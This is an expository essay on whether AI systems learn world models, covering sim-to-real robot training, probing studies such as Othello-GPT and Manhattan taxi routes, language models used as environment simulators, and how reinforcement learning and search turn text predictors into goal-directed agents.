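Training on a wide range of conditions can make a policy too cautious. Suppose a two-fingered gripper lifts a glass weighing 300 grams, or 2.94 newtons. Each finger must press with at least 2.94 / (2μ) newtons, where μ is the coefficient of friction between finger and glass. If μ is 0.6 for dry glass and 0.2 for wet, which are invented but reasonable values, the minimum force is about 2.5 newtons for a dry glass and 7.4 for a wet one. A policy trained only on dry glasses would drop the wet one. A policy trained on both but without memory would have to press with 7.4 newtons every time, which might crack a thin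 glass. A policy with memory can press gently at first and tighten its grip if it detects a slip.

OpenAI found signs that the hand adapted in this way. When the researchers erased its network's memory partway through a simulated run, the hand turned the cube more slowly for a while and then recovered. AdA adapted similarly to hidden rules, whereas the hand was adapting to hidden friction and weight. OpenAI's software also made the practice harder as the hand improved, by automatically widening the range of physical properties.

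### Walking and flying

In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal only in simulation, then sent it across mud, snow, rubble and thick vegetation. In 2021 Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who had led its robotics team, said on the podcast transcribed in Weights & Biases' *What could make AI conscious?* that programs had made humanoids walk in simulators for years, "but none of it works in reality". The ANYmal results had already shown that this was too pessimistic for four-legged robots.

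They trained the robot in two stages. First they trained a "teacher" policy that received facts no real robot would have, such as the exact shape of the ground and the friction under each foot. They then trained a "student" to choose the same movements without a camera, using only recent readings from the robot's joints and motion sensors. If a foot met resistance too early, the student could respond to the pattern of readings by lifting the leg higher. A year later Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran thousands of simulated robots at once on a single graphics processor. They trained a policy for flat ground in under four minutes and one for rough ground in about twenty.

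A racing drone called Swift went further and beat human champions. *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes how it flew through a course of gates using its own camera and motion sensor. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots, and its fastest lap was half a second quicker than the best human one. The researchers trained it in simulation, recorded how its real flights differed from the simulated ones, added those differences to the simulator and trained it again. Swift knew the course layout in advance, and it had not learned to recover from a crash, which human pilots can often do.

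### Why legs are easier than plates

The most important object to simulate for a walking robot is its own body, which engineers can measure once. The ground varies, but a program can generate slopes, steps and bumps from a few numbers. Small errors rarely matter, since a foot that lands two centimetres from the intended spot usually still holds the robot up. It is also easy to write a reward for moving at the requested speed without falling or wasting energy.

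Clearing a table is the opposite in nearly every respect. The robot has to handle plates, cutlery, a laptop and a napkin, which differ in shape, weight and stiffness. Simulators model sloshing wine and folding cloth slowly or badly. An error of two centimetres can make the gripper knock over a wine glass instead of closing on its stem. The robot also finds objects with cameras, so differences between simulated and real images matter more than they did for ANYmal, which walked without vision. Randomizing the simulator helps only with variations that someone has thought to include. An engineer can easily vary the friction of a plate, but that doesn't prepare the robot for a candle if the simulator has none.

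Rewards are another problem. A reward for moving forward without falling covers much of walking, but clearing a table, folding a napkin and closing a laptop would each need their own. A model that watches and rates videos, as Gemini did for SIMA 2, might provide these scores, but it would not simulate the physics.

### Was chess the wrong place to start?

Long before this, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that researchers should start with sensing and movement rather than reasoning. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he objected that a chess program receives a world that people have already divided into pieces, squares and legal moves. In his view, intelligence consists mostly of making such divisions from raw sensation. He also noted that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could move around and sense their surroundings well, then added human reasoning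 comparatively quickly. He inferred that reasoning must be fairly simple once those abilities are in place. He therefore built simple but complete robots, such as the six-legged Genghis, which walked using many small linked reflexes and had no central model of the world.

Hans Moravec, another roboticist, had made a related observation in *Mind Children* (1988). It was fairly easy to get computers to adult level at draughts or on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. People now call this *Moravec's paradox*. He also explained it by evolution, arguing that human perception and movement feel effortless because they are old and highly developed, while abstract thought is recent and we are not very good at it. The SIMA Team thought the paradox still held in 2025, and gave clearing a dinner table as an example of a task that was still harder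 than chess.

The Rubik's Cube hand closely fits Moravec's observation. A standard algorithm solved the puzzle, which most people find difficult. But the hand needed 13,000 years of practice to learn to hold and turn the cube, which most people can do while talking, and it still failed most of the time on hard scrambles.

Walking and drone racing fit the paradox less well. Both depend on fast perception and movement, and Swift beat some of the world's best drone pilots. If the paradox means that sensing and moving are hard for machines in general, these results contradict it. They don't contradict a narrower version, in which a physical skill is hard for reward-trained agents when engineers can't simulate it accurately or score it automatically. Unlike an account based only on how long ago each skill evolved, this version would explain why a drone could outrace a champion before a robot could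 reliably clear a table.

The evidence partly supports Brooks's objection. The successful policies look rather like what he recommended, since ANYmal and Swift turn sensor readings into movements without searching through possible futures. Video games contributed more to these robots than chess did. None of the four robot systems used AlphaZero's tree search, but OpenAI trained its robot hand with the system it had used for Dota 2, which trains policies on huge amounts of simulated experience. Brooks also held that a robot should use the world itself in place of a model, and the evidence goes against him on this point. Apart from QT-Opt's arms, these robots did most of their learning inside a model of the world that engineers had written.

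### Why OpenAI stopped in 2020

OpenAI had expected the same methods to take it from the cube to general-purpose robots. But it gave up robotics research in October 2020, a year after presenting the hand. The public learned of this only the following July, when Zaremba mentioned on the podcast that he had disbanded the team.

His main reason was the lack of data for robots. He said the team had believed it could "go very far with self-generated data and reinforcement learning", but OpenAI was making its fastest progress in fields where large amounts of data already existed. He now thought pretraining offered "100X cheaper IQ points", with other techniques to follow. Language models could pretrain on the internet's text, but nothing comparable existed for robots. He thought a powerful video model might fill the gap, but it would need far more computing power than a text model and might then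 be too slow to control a robot in real time.

An OpenAI spokesperson gave VentureBeat a slightly different explanation, that the company could advance reinforcement learning faster by other means, such as training models on human feedback. VentureBeat also pointed to the cost of robotics and to OpenAI's growing interest in products it could sell. These reasons are compatible, and none of them is that the hand had failed. Zaremba still believed in the team's approach and said that a robotics company should probably have continued with it. But OpenAI's aim was AGI, and he had come to think that text was a better investment for that. The company returned to robotics in 2024, then dissolved its second stand-alone team in 2026, as Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*.

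When asked how he would build a robotics company now, Zaremba said he would hire many people to operate robots, collect a million recorded runs and train a model on them. He thought researchers were so excited about reinforcement learning that they almost shied away from supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples of the right answer. He kept being surprised by how far supervised learning went.

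## Why would a program that predicts text acquire a model of the world?

OpenAI moved from robots to text partly because the text already existed. Leo Gao had already given a more theoretical reason in 2020, when he argued that pretraining could yield a world model. Eventually, he thought, a program would have no other way to improve its predictions. His argument rests on five claims:

1. Text describes the entire world, while a record of Go moves describes only a board.
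2. Training lowers a program's *loss*, a number that measures how badly it predicts the next token.
3. Once a program has learned grammar, it can lower the loss further only by modelling the people and things that the text is about.
4. Larger models keep lowering the loss, as GPT-3 suggested.
5. Larger models will therefore have better models of the world.

Gao called the last claim his biggest assumption and the one most likely to be wrong. He accepted that GPT-3 often failed to predict what would happen in simple situations and that adding parameters might not fix this.

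### What a correct prediction is worth

The usual loss for a language model is the *cross-entropy*. For a text of *T* tokens, it is

*L* = −(1/*T*) × Σ log₂ *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

Here *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁) is the probability the model assigned to the token the writer used, given the tokens before it. The sum runs over all the tokens, and the result is in bits per token. A model that assigned every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

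Suppose a model has to predict the last word of "The wine glass slid off the tray, hit the stone floor and shattered." If it has learned grammar but little about glass, it might give "shattered" a probability of 0.2 and divide the rest among other verbs, such as "bounced" and "melted". Encoding the word would then take −log₂ 0.2, or about 2.32 bits. A model that has learned that glass tends to break on stone might give it 0.8, and encoding the word would take about 0.32 bits, which is 2 bits fewer.

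If this is the only word in a 500-token passage that depends on how glass behaves, those 2 bits lower the average loss by just 0.004 bits per token. Grammar affects nearly every word, so it has a much larger effect on the loss and a model learns it sooner. Gao illustrated this with made-up proportions, in which stringing plausible words together gets a model halfway to perfect prediction, and then grammar, staying on topic and logical consistency each cover half of the remaining distance in turn.

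Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because writers make different choices. Suppose 80% of writers would end the sentence with "shattered" and 20% with "broke". A model does best by giving the two words exactly those probabilities, and its average loss is then 0.72 bits. This minimum is the *entropy* of the text. Gao thought models would most likely get close to it, and that a model which reached it would write text nobody could tell from a person's. But he said nobody knew how close a model had to get before its predictions about the world became useful.

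The loss depends on what people write, which isn't always accurate. If many writers repeat a false belief about glass, a model lowers its loss by predicting that belief. Allowing for this, Gao expected a good language model's forecasts to resemble those of an average person on the internet, which he considered good enough for many purposes.

His third claim is easier to dispute. A model could learn that "glass", "stone floor" and "shattered" tend to occur together without representing a glass, a floor or a fall, and its loss on this sentence would be just as low. To tell the difference, researchers have to look inside the network or test it in situations where word associations and a model of the world would lead to different predictions.

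### The board inside Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, examined the inside of a network whose world, the board game Othello, was small enough to check completely. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour, so one move can alter squares far from the new disc.

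The researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves such as "E3, D3, C4". Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. They gave it no rules or board, or even any indication that C4 is next to C5. They trained it only to predict the next move. Most of the training games consisted of random legal moves, so good strategy wouldn't help it predict them. After 20 million of these games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

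Memorizing games cannot explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on the test games was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then looked for the board inside the network. As a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*. A *probe* is a small program that researchers train to predict some fact from the activations, such as whether square E6 is empty, black or white. Li and colleagues could work out the true board from the moves, so they had correct answers to train their probes with. The best probe got 1.7% of the squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on the activations of an untrained network, so the probe was not simply computing the board by itself.

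This only worked with a probe that had two layers. A simpler *linear* probe, which multiplies the activations by weights and adds them up, was wrong at least 20% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found out why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, which changes with every move, rather than whether the disc is black or white. When they trained linear probes to predict "mine", "yours" or "empty", the accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

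### Changing the board

A network might contain information that it never uses. Li and colleagues therefore stopped Othello-GPT partway through its calculation and adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They then let the network finish and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board.

The predictions mostly followed the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it left out. Judged against the new board, its original predictions averaged 2.68 errors. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, where a memorized list of games would be no help, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result, 0.10 errors, by adding a fixed list of numbers to each layer's activations.

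A network trained to predict a sequence can form an internal record of what the sequence describes and use that record to make its predictions. This supports the least obvious step in Gao's argument, at least for a tiny world with exact rules. The result doesn't seem to depend on one network design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar features of the board.

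But Othello-GPT doesn't always rely on the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often had the right list of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it had the complete board. They suggest that it also learned shortcuts. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of those are legal, so a network can often find the legal moves without tracking every disc.

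Researchers who study the insides of networks often call a record like this a world model. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines the term as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state, and distinguishes it from the predictive world models used in reinforcement learning. A robot clearing a table would need the first kind to keep track of where a glass is and the second to predict what will happen if it pushes the glass.

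### Places and dates in Llama 2

Othello-GPT never processed an ordinary sentence. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, applied probes to Llama 2, a text-only model from Meta that had learned from ordinary writing. They fed it the name of a place and recorded the activations at the last token of the name. They then looked for the set of weights **W** that made this quantity as small as possible:

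‖**Y** − **AW**‖² + λ‖**W**‖²

Each row of **A** holds the activations for one place, and the matching row of **Y** holds its true latitude and longitude. The first term measures how far the predicted locations are from the real ones. The second keeps the weights small, which makes it harder for the probe to fit accidental patterns. For dates, **Y** holds years instead of coordinates.

The researchers used place names from around the world, the United States and New York City. According to the summary in *Automatic Mapping of Anatomical Landmarks from Free-Text Using Large Language Models* (2024), a nonlinear probe did little better than a linear one, so the model's activations contain location in a fairly simple form. *More than Correlation* (2023) reports similar results for two other language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, whose later layers contain more information about location.

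More recently, *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used a probe that can also find curved arrangements. The paper tested the smallest Llama 2 model on 29,503 songs, books and films released between 1950 and 2020, and on 17,381 places in the mainland United States. The probe was trained on half of the names and tested on the rest. It recovered structure for time and space from phrases as short as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody".

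These results show that a model can learn where places are without travelling or looking at a map. They are weaker evidence than the Othello experiments about how it learned this. Encyclopedias print coordinates and release dates, so a model may have learned many of them directly instead of, for example, inferring locations from descriptions of journeys. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information to work out which of two cities is further north. To test that, researchers would have to change the activations and see whether the answer changed, as they did in the Othello experiments.

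### A map of Manhattan with impossible streets

If a network can learn a game board by predicting moves, it might learn a street map by predicting directions. Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested this with New York taxi rides in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They took real pickup and drop-off points in Manhattan and computed routes between them on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave the start, the destination and a list of directions such as north or east. They trained separate networks on the shortest routes, on the shortest routes after randomly changing street lengths to imitate traffic, and on random wandering.

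All three networks did extremely well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and a linear probe could recover the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then checked whether the networks treated an intersection as the same place when the taxi reached it by different routes. If the destination is the same, the same directions should be possible from there. They also introduced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one, after which a driver with an accurate map would find another route.

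| Training routes | Pairs of routes to the same place treated alike | Valid routes without detours | With 1% of turns replaced | With 10% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, with imitated traffic | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random wandering | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

In the 1% test, the researchers replaced 1% of the turns rather than blocking 1% of the streets, as Quanta Magazine describes it. A 40-turn route would have about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one replaced turn. If that length was typical, the network trained on shortest routes failed on most of the trips that went off course.

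The researchers also tried to draw the map that each network's directions implied. Their software added a false street only when real streets could not account for the directions. Even for the network trained on random wandering, the map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing above other streets. Occasional errors could not explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to directions from the true map, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

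### How a wrong model can make good predictions

A program can make almost entirely legal moves in a game without having any information about the board. Vafa and colleagues show this with a simplified version of Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the whole grid is full. Suppose a program gives each column a probability of one in seven, regardless of the earlier moves. Its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full. Anyone who scored it on legal moves would wrongly conclude that it had almost mastered the board.

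A test of the next move alone can miss differences between situations, because different situations can allow the same next move. If a column holds 1,000 discs, it accepts another disc whether it is empty or has one disc in it, and the difference affects which moves are legal only after 999 more discs. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from formal language theory, guarantees that for any two states that really differ, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other, but that sequence may be long.

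This bears on Gao's question of how close to perfect is close enough. For worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules, Vafa and colleagues proved that a model which always gets the set of possible next tokens exactly right has recovered the rules completely, but that a model can be almost always right and have recovered none of them. Gao's argument is therefore safest for perfect prediction, which no real model achieves. When prediction is imperfect, a lower loss may come from a better model of the world or from better shortcuts.

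The training data seem to matter a lot. The shortest routes never include a wrong turn, so a network trained on them gets no practice at recovering from one, whereas random wandering covers the city in every direction. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on their tests and kept playing legally after it was forced to change moves. The version trained on about 110,000 championship games failed almost immediately, even though it had performed similarly on older tests. Real writing is varied, but it is more like the championship games in that people choose what to write about and rarely record every uninteresting thing that could have happened.

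They also tested large language models on seating puzzles with three people and three seats. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 solved 98% of the puzzles when the clues gave the full arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it treated them alike only 25% of the time. These models had learned from ordinary text, so the inconsistency isn't limited to small networks trained on taxi routes.

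### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could use the shapes of planets' orbits to predict where the planets would be. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits with a law of gravity that also applied to other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that learned to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would make it easier to find general laws like Newton's.

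They simulated planets moving around stars and trained a network on 10 million sequences of positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 means that the predictions account for all the variation. The researchers then trained it further to output the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

*F* = *G* × *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. If the network had already organized its knowledge around masses and distances, it should have needed only a few examples to learn this formula. When the researchers gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest badly.

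They repeated the test with 10,000 solar systems and used software to search for the formula that best described the network's answers. They got a different formula for each of five samples of galaxies, and none resembled Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they trained a comparison model on the true masses, positions and velocities, the same software found the correct law every time.

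Part of this failure may come from the choice of test. The force on a planet is directly proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star, so tracking it would barely help a network predict positions. The comparison model was given the masses, which was a large advantage. But mass can't explain the whole failure, because three of the five formulas also left out distance, which strongly affects an orbit.

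The same study returned to Othello and had networks trained on game records output the whole board. The networks often got some discs wrong, but the boards they produced allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true boards. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks recover "enough of" the board to predict the next move. This is hard to reconcile with a complete internal board, but it fits the shortcuts that Nanda and colleagues found.

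Quanta Magazine concludes more broadly that today's systems seem to learn "bags of heuristics", or many separate rules of thumb, instead of world models. That description fits the taxi networks trained on shortest routes, but it fits Othello-GPT less well, because changing how its activations represented one disc changed its moves in the way the rules require. A network can have an accurate record of some parts of its world and rules of thumb for others, and the loss doesn't show how much of each it has.

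### Language models as simulators

The tests so far have looked for a model of the world that a network picked up as a by-product of prediction. Developers can also train for one directly, using text that records an agent's actions and what happened after each one. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that predicting such a text trains two abilities at once. The network needs to learn how the world responds in order to predict what happens after an action, and it needs to learn a policy for choosing actions in order to predict what the agent does next.

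Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind Othello-GPT, tested how well language models can do the first of these. Their study, *From Word to World*, appeared at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2026. They used five environments in which an agent types an action and receives a written reply:

- ALFWorld is a simulated home, with tasks such as cooling a mug and putting it in the coffee machine.
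- SciWorld is a simple laboratory for experiments on heat, electricity and other topics.
- TextWorld is a text adventure game with rooms and objects.
- WebShop is a shopping site where the agent searches for products and buys one.
- StableToolBench imitates software tools that return data on request.

The language model took the place of the environment. Given the history and the latest action, it had to predict the environment's reply and whether the agent had completed the task. Without any examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 exactly matched the real reply 65% of the time in ALFWorld and 57% in SciWorld. Three examples raised these figures to 77% and 73%. The researchers then trained two small text-only models on tens of thousands of recorded runs. One, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 99.9% in ALFWorld and 98.6% in SciWorld, but only 79% in WebShop and 49% in StableToolBench.

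The near-perfect scores need qualification. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the simulator started with a full description of the hidden state, including what was inside every closed cupboard, so it didn't have to infer what the agent would find. The physics is also much simpler than in a real kitchen, because the agent picks up a mug by typing a command and the mug doesn't slip.

These experiments also test Gao's riskiest assumption on a small scale. In the three environments with fixed rules, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was almost as accurate as one with 7 billion. In WebShop and StableToolBench, where replies are much more varied, larger models were clearly better.

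### Do the errors build up?

A simulator that is right 99% of the time could still be useless after 50 steps if each mistake leads to others. Li and colleagues therefore let agents attempt whole tasks in the simulation, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of these replays by the agents' success rate when they worked in the real environment from the start. A ratio of 1 means that the replays succeeded as often as the agents did when they worked directly in the real environment.

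With Qwen2.5-7B as the simulator, the average ratio for seven agents was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld. In WebShop it was only 0.67, mainly because the model couldn't invent realistic search results. When the researchers started the simulation with real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

The simulator was trained only on runs from GPT-4o, and it was also less reliable for agents that behaved differently. In a smaller SciWorld experiment, the ratio for the weaker GPT-4o-mini was 0.49. It rose to 0.81 when the researchers trained the simulator on the same number of runs from four different agents, none of which was GPT-4o-mini. As with the taxi routes, more varied behaviour in the training data made the model more reliable.

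### When a simulator helped an agent

Simulated experience could replace some real practice. In SciWorld, an agent trained on 1,000 successful runs from the simulator did about as well as one trained on 1,000 real runs, and an agent trained on both sets did better than either. Training an agent to predict the environment's replies before training it to act also helped. The published version of *From Word to World* reports that this led to a 15% gain on SciWorld after reinforcement learning.

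A simulator can also help an agent avoid mistakes it can't undo. In WebShop, the task ends as soon as the agent buys something, so Li and colleagues had agents simulate each purchase first and go ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With up to ten such checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 34.9%. GPT-4-turbo's rose much more, from 17.7% to 33.3%, with up to two checks. Allowing more checks didn't always help. GPT-5 gained 2.8 percentage points with up to four checks but only 0.5 with up to 50. The researchers suspect that repeated checks change the history the agent is responding to, leading it into situations where the simulator is less accurate.

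## How does a text predictor become an agent that pursues goals?

The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games accurately tracked the board, but it was not trained to win.

Models trained on ordinary text have a similar limitation. If a story describes a clumsy waiter with a tray of glasses, a good model may predict that he will drop them, and its loss doesn't depend on whether anyone wanted him to. Much writing describes people pursuing goals, so a model learns a good deal about how burglars plan robberies and how detectives catch them, but pretraining doesn't give it either goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) say in *The Hot Mess of AI* that language models are not optimizers before reinforcement learning, meaning they don't work to make some quantity as large or as small as possible. Further training can make them act like optimizers, and so can software that searches through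 their predictions.

### Searching through predicted futures

In a 2020 essay, Gao described such a search for an agent trying to get as many paperclips as possible. Software would prompt the model, in ordinary language, for the agent's possible next actions, the result of each, and the number of paperclips it would have at the end. For example, a prompt might ask how many paperclips the agent could get by spending $100 with the cheapest seller on eBay. A Monte Carlo tree search, like AlphaZero's, would repeat these prompts along many imagined sequences of actions and pick the action with the best results. The model would then break that action into smaller steps and translate them into computer commands or key presses. Gao called this more of a thought experiment than a forecast, because GPT-3's predictions about the world weren't good enough.

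Three years later, Hao, Gu and colleagues tested a similar design, called Reasoning via Planning, in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023). They used one prompt to have LLaMA-33B, a text-only model from Meta, judge which action to take, and another to have it predict the state that would follow. One test was Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging up to five blocks into the required stacks. The state is a written description of where the blocks are, and an action is an instruction such as "pick up the orange block".

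The search chose which action to examine next using a rule much like AlphaZero's, which scores each action by its estimated future reward plus a bonus if it has rarely been tried. In Blocksworld, an action's reward depended on the probability the model assigned to it and how many of the puzzle's requirements the predicted state would meet.

| Method | Solvable in 2 steps | In 4 steps | In 6 steps |
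|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B writes one plan | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B writes ten plans, and any may succeed | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4 writes one plan | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| LLaMA-33B with 20 rounds of search | 100% | 88% | 42% |

Ten separate plans helped very little, so extra attempts can't explain the improvement. In one puzzle, LLaMA met the second requirement first, by putting the orange block on the red one, which prevented it from meeting the other. The search made the same mistake in its early rounds, then went back and found another order.

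In an experiment by Hao and colleagues, LLaMA could predict the effect of moving a block well enough when the software prompted it to. It mainly lacked a procedure for making those predictions before choosing a move, rather than the internal world model that Hao and colleagues say language models lack.

The surrounding software also listed the legal moves and checked whether each predicted state met the goal, two tasks Gao had wanted the model to do. On school mathematics problems, the model had to propose its own intermediate questions and rate its own steps. Ten rounds of search got 48.6% of these problems right, compared with 46.8% for taking the most common of ten answers. Search may help much less when nothing outside the model can check its progress. Methods described in the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) judge each step on more evidence, by scoring the whole chain of reasoning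 so far or by continuing it to a final answer.

### Acting through a computer

An agent can also take an action and observe the result instead of imagining it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) used a simple version of this loop in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, with a different Blocksworld where the blocks have unknown heights. The model writes a command to measure block *a*, and the software adds a slightly inaccurate reading, such as 9.65 cm, to the text. The model can then reason in writing at any length before giving its next command.

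The model still produces one token after another, but its output now affects the text it receives. In pretraining, the sentence about the glasses ended with "time" whatever the model predicted. In this loop, the model receives the height of block *b* only if it measures that block.

If the commands go to a real computer, they have real effects. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI edit files, run programs and respond to error messages. With the right permissions, similar agents can send an email or order a replacement wine glass, so they can act on the world without a body.

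Such agents can still be poor at finishing long, repetitive jobs. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code and Codex CLI to collect a set number of valid items from software projects. A separate program checked for duplicates and counted the rest. The agents completed many of the tasks that required 50 items, but when the tasks required 100, they succeeded in only three of nine attempts under each set of conditions.

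### Where the goal is during a long task

It isn't obvious how a language model keeps to a goal. Most language models are *transformers*, which process each token through a fixed stack of layers. A later token can use information from earlier ones, but the information moves up at least one layer each time. The model therefore can't pass an intention from token to token indefinitely, because it would run out of layers.

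In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct as it wrote programs with two to four subtasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They found 122 *attention heads*, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens, whose combined output identified the next subtask. About 90% of the time, they could turn this output into a broadly accurate description of the subtask three tokens before its code began. When they inserted the output into the model's processing of an unfinished program in another programming language, the model usually carried out the same subtask with different code. The output therefore represented the subtask rather than the exact tokens to write.

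They propose that the model works out its goal again at each step from the written instructions, rather than storing it, and compares it with the progress visible in the text so far. As evidence, they could redirect the model to a different subtask midway through by changing what these 122 heads received from the instructions. Other heads also matter, though. Cutting off the 122 from the instructions left performance largely intact, while cutting off a wider set of 250 reduced it sharply.

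### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning, unlike search or tools, changes the model itself. For example, in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3 Base, a pretrained language model. They gave it problems with answers that a program could check and asked it to write out its reasoning before each answer. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and in the right format. No person showed the model how to reason or graded the steps.

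The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the model answer each question several times and compares the results. The *advantage* of answer *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *m*) / *d*

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for that answer, *m* is the average reward in the group and *d* is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Training makes tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and tokens in answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight answers are wrong, their rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from the question, much as XLand's agents learned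 little from tasks that were far too hard.

Pretraining matters so much here because a network with random weights would almost never write a correct proof or calculation, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. DeepSeek's pretrained model already solved 15.6% of the problems on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and reinforcement learning raised this to 77.9%. During this training, the model, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote longer and longer answers and began to check its work and try other approaches when it got stuck. It learned to do some of this searching within a single stretch of text, while Hao and colleagues had needed separate search software.

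R1-Zero was rewarded for correct answers, so its training environment was almost as narrow as AlphaZero's. Its more polished successor, DeepSeek-R1, couldn't use a search engine or a calculator. But Guo and colleagues noted that training environments for tool use aren't hard to build. A developer can put the model in the loop from Blocksworld or Claude Code and reward it when the whole task succeeds, such as when a repaired program passes its tests. The model then learns from the results of its actions, as a game-playing program does, but it starts with what it learned from text.

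### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

Gao started with a world model and asked how to turn it into an agent. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, approached the question from the other end. They proved that an agent which can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a model that predicts how its environment responds to its actions. The proof makes these assumptions:

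- The environment has a finite number of states, its rules don't change, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other.
- The agent observes the complete state and has at least two possible actions. Given the same history and goal, it always does the same thing.
- For any goal made up of at most *n* smaller goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. A δ of 0.1 means it does at least 90% as well.

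The proof works by giving the agent choices. Suppose a gripper sometimes slips on a wet glass, and a researcher tells the robot to grip it ten times and bet on one of two results: at most three slips, or at least four. A competent robot will pick the likelier result, and its actions will show which one it picked. The researcher can then move the dividing line up and down until the choice changes, and estimate from this how often the gripper slips. Nobody has to look inside the network. If *P* is the true probability of an outcome, the error in the estimate is at most

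√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an outcome with a probability of 0.2 and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most 0.30 for an agent that handles goals with five parts, and at most 0.09 for one that handles goals with 50. The requirement doesn't apply to an agent whose goals involve only the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can behave perfectly without its behaviour revealing anything about these probabilities.

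They also tested their method in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the third assumption, but the recovered model still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Richens and colleagues present the theorem as an answer to Brooks, who thought an agent could use the world itself in place of a model. If the assumptions hold, an agent without an explicit model still has the equivalent information in its policy. But the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan, that it could have learned it from text, or that any particular language model is general enough for the theorem to apply. The taxi networks that failed after a few wrong turns clearly were not general enough. An agent can also satisfy the conditions while knowing very little about rare events, such as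 a candle setting fire to a napkin.

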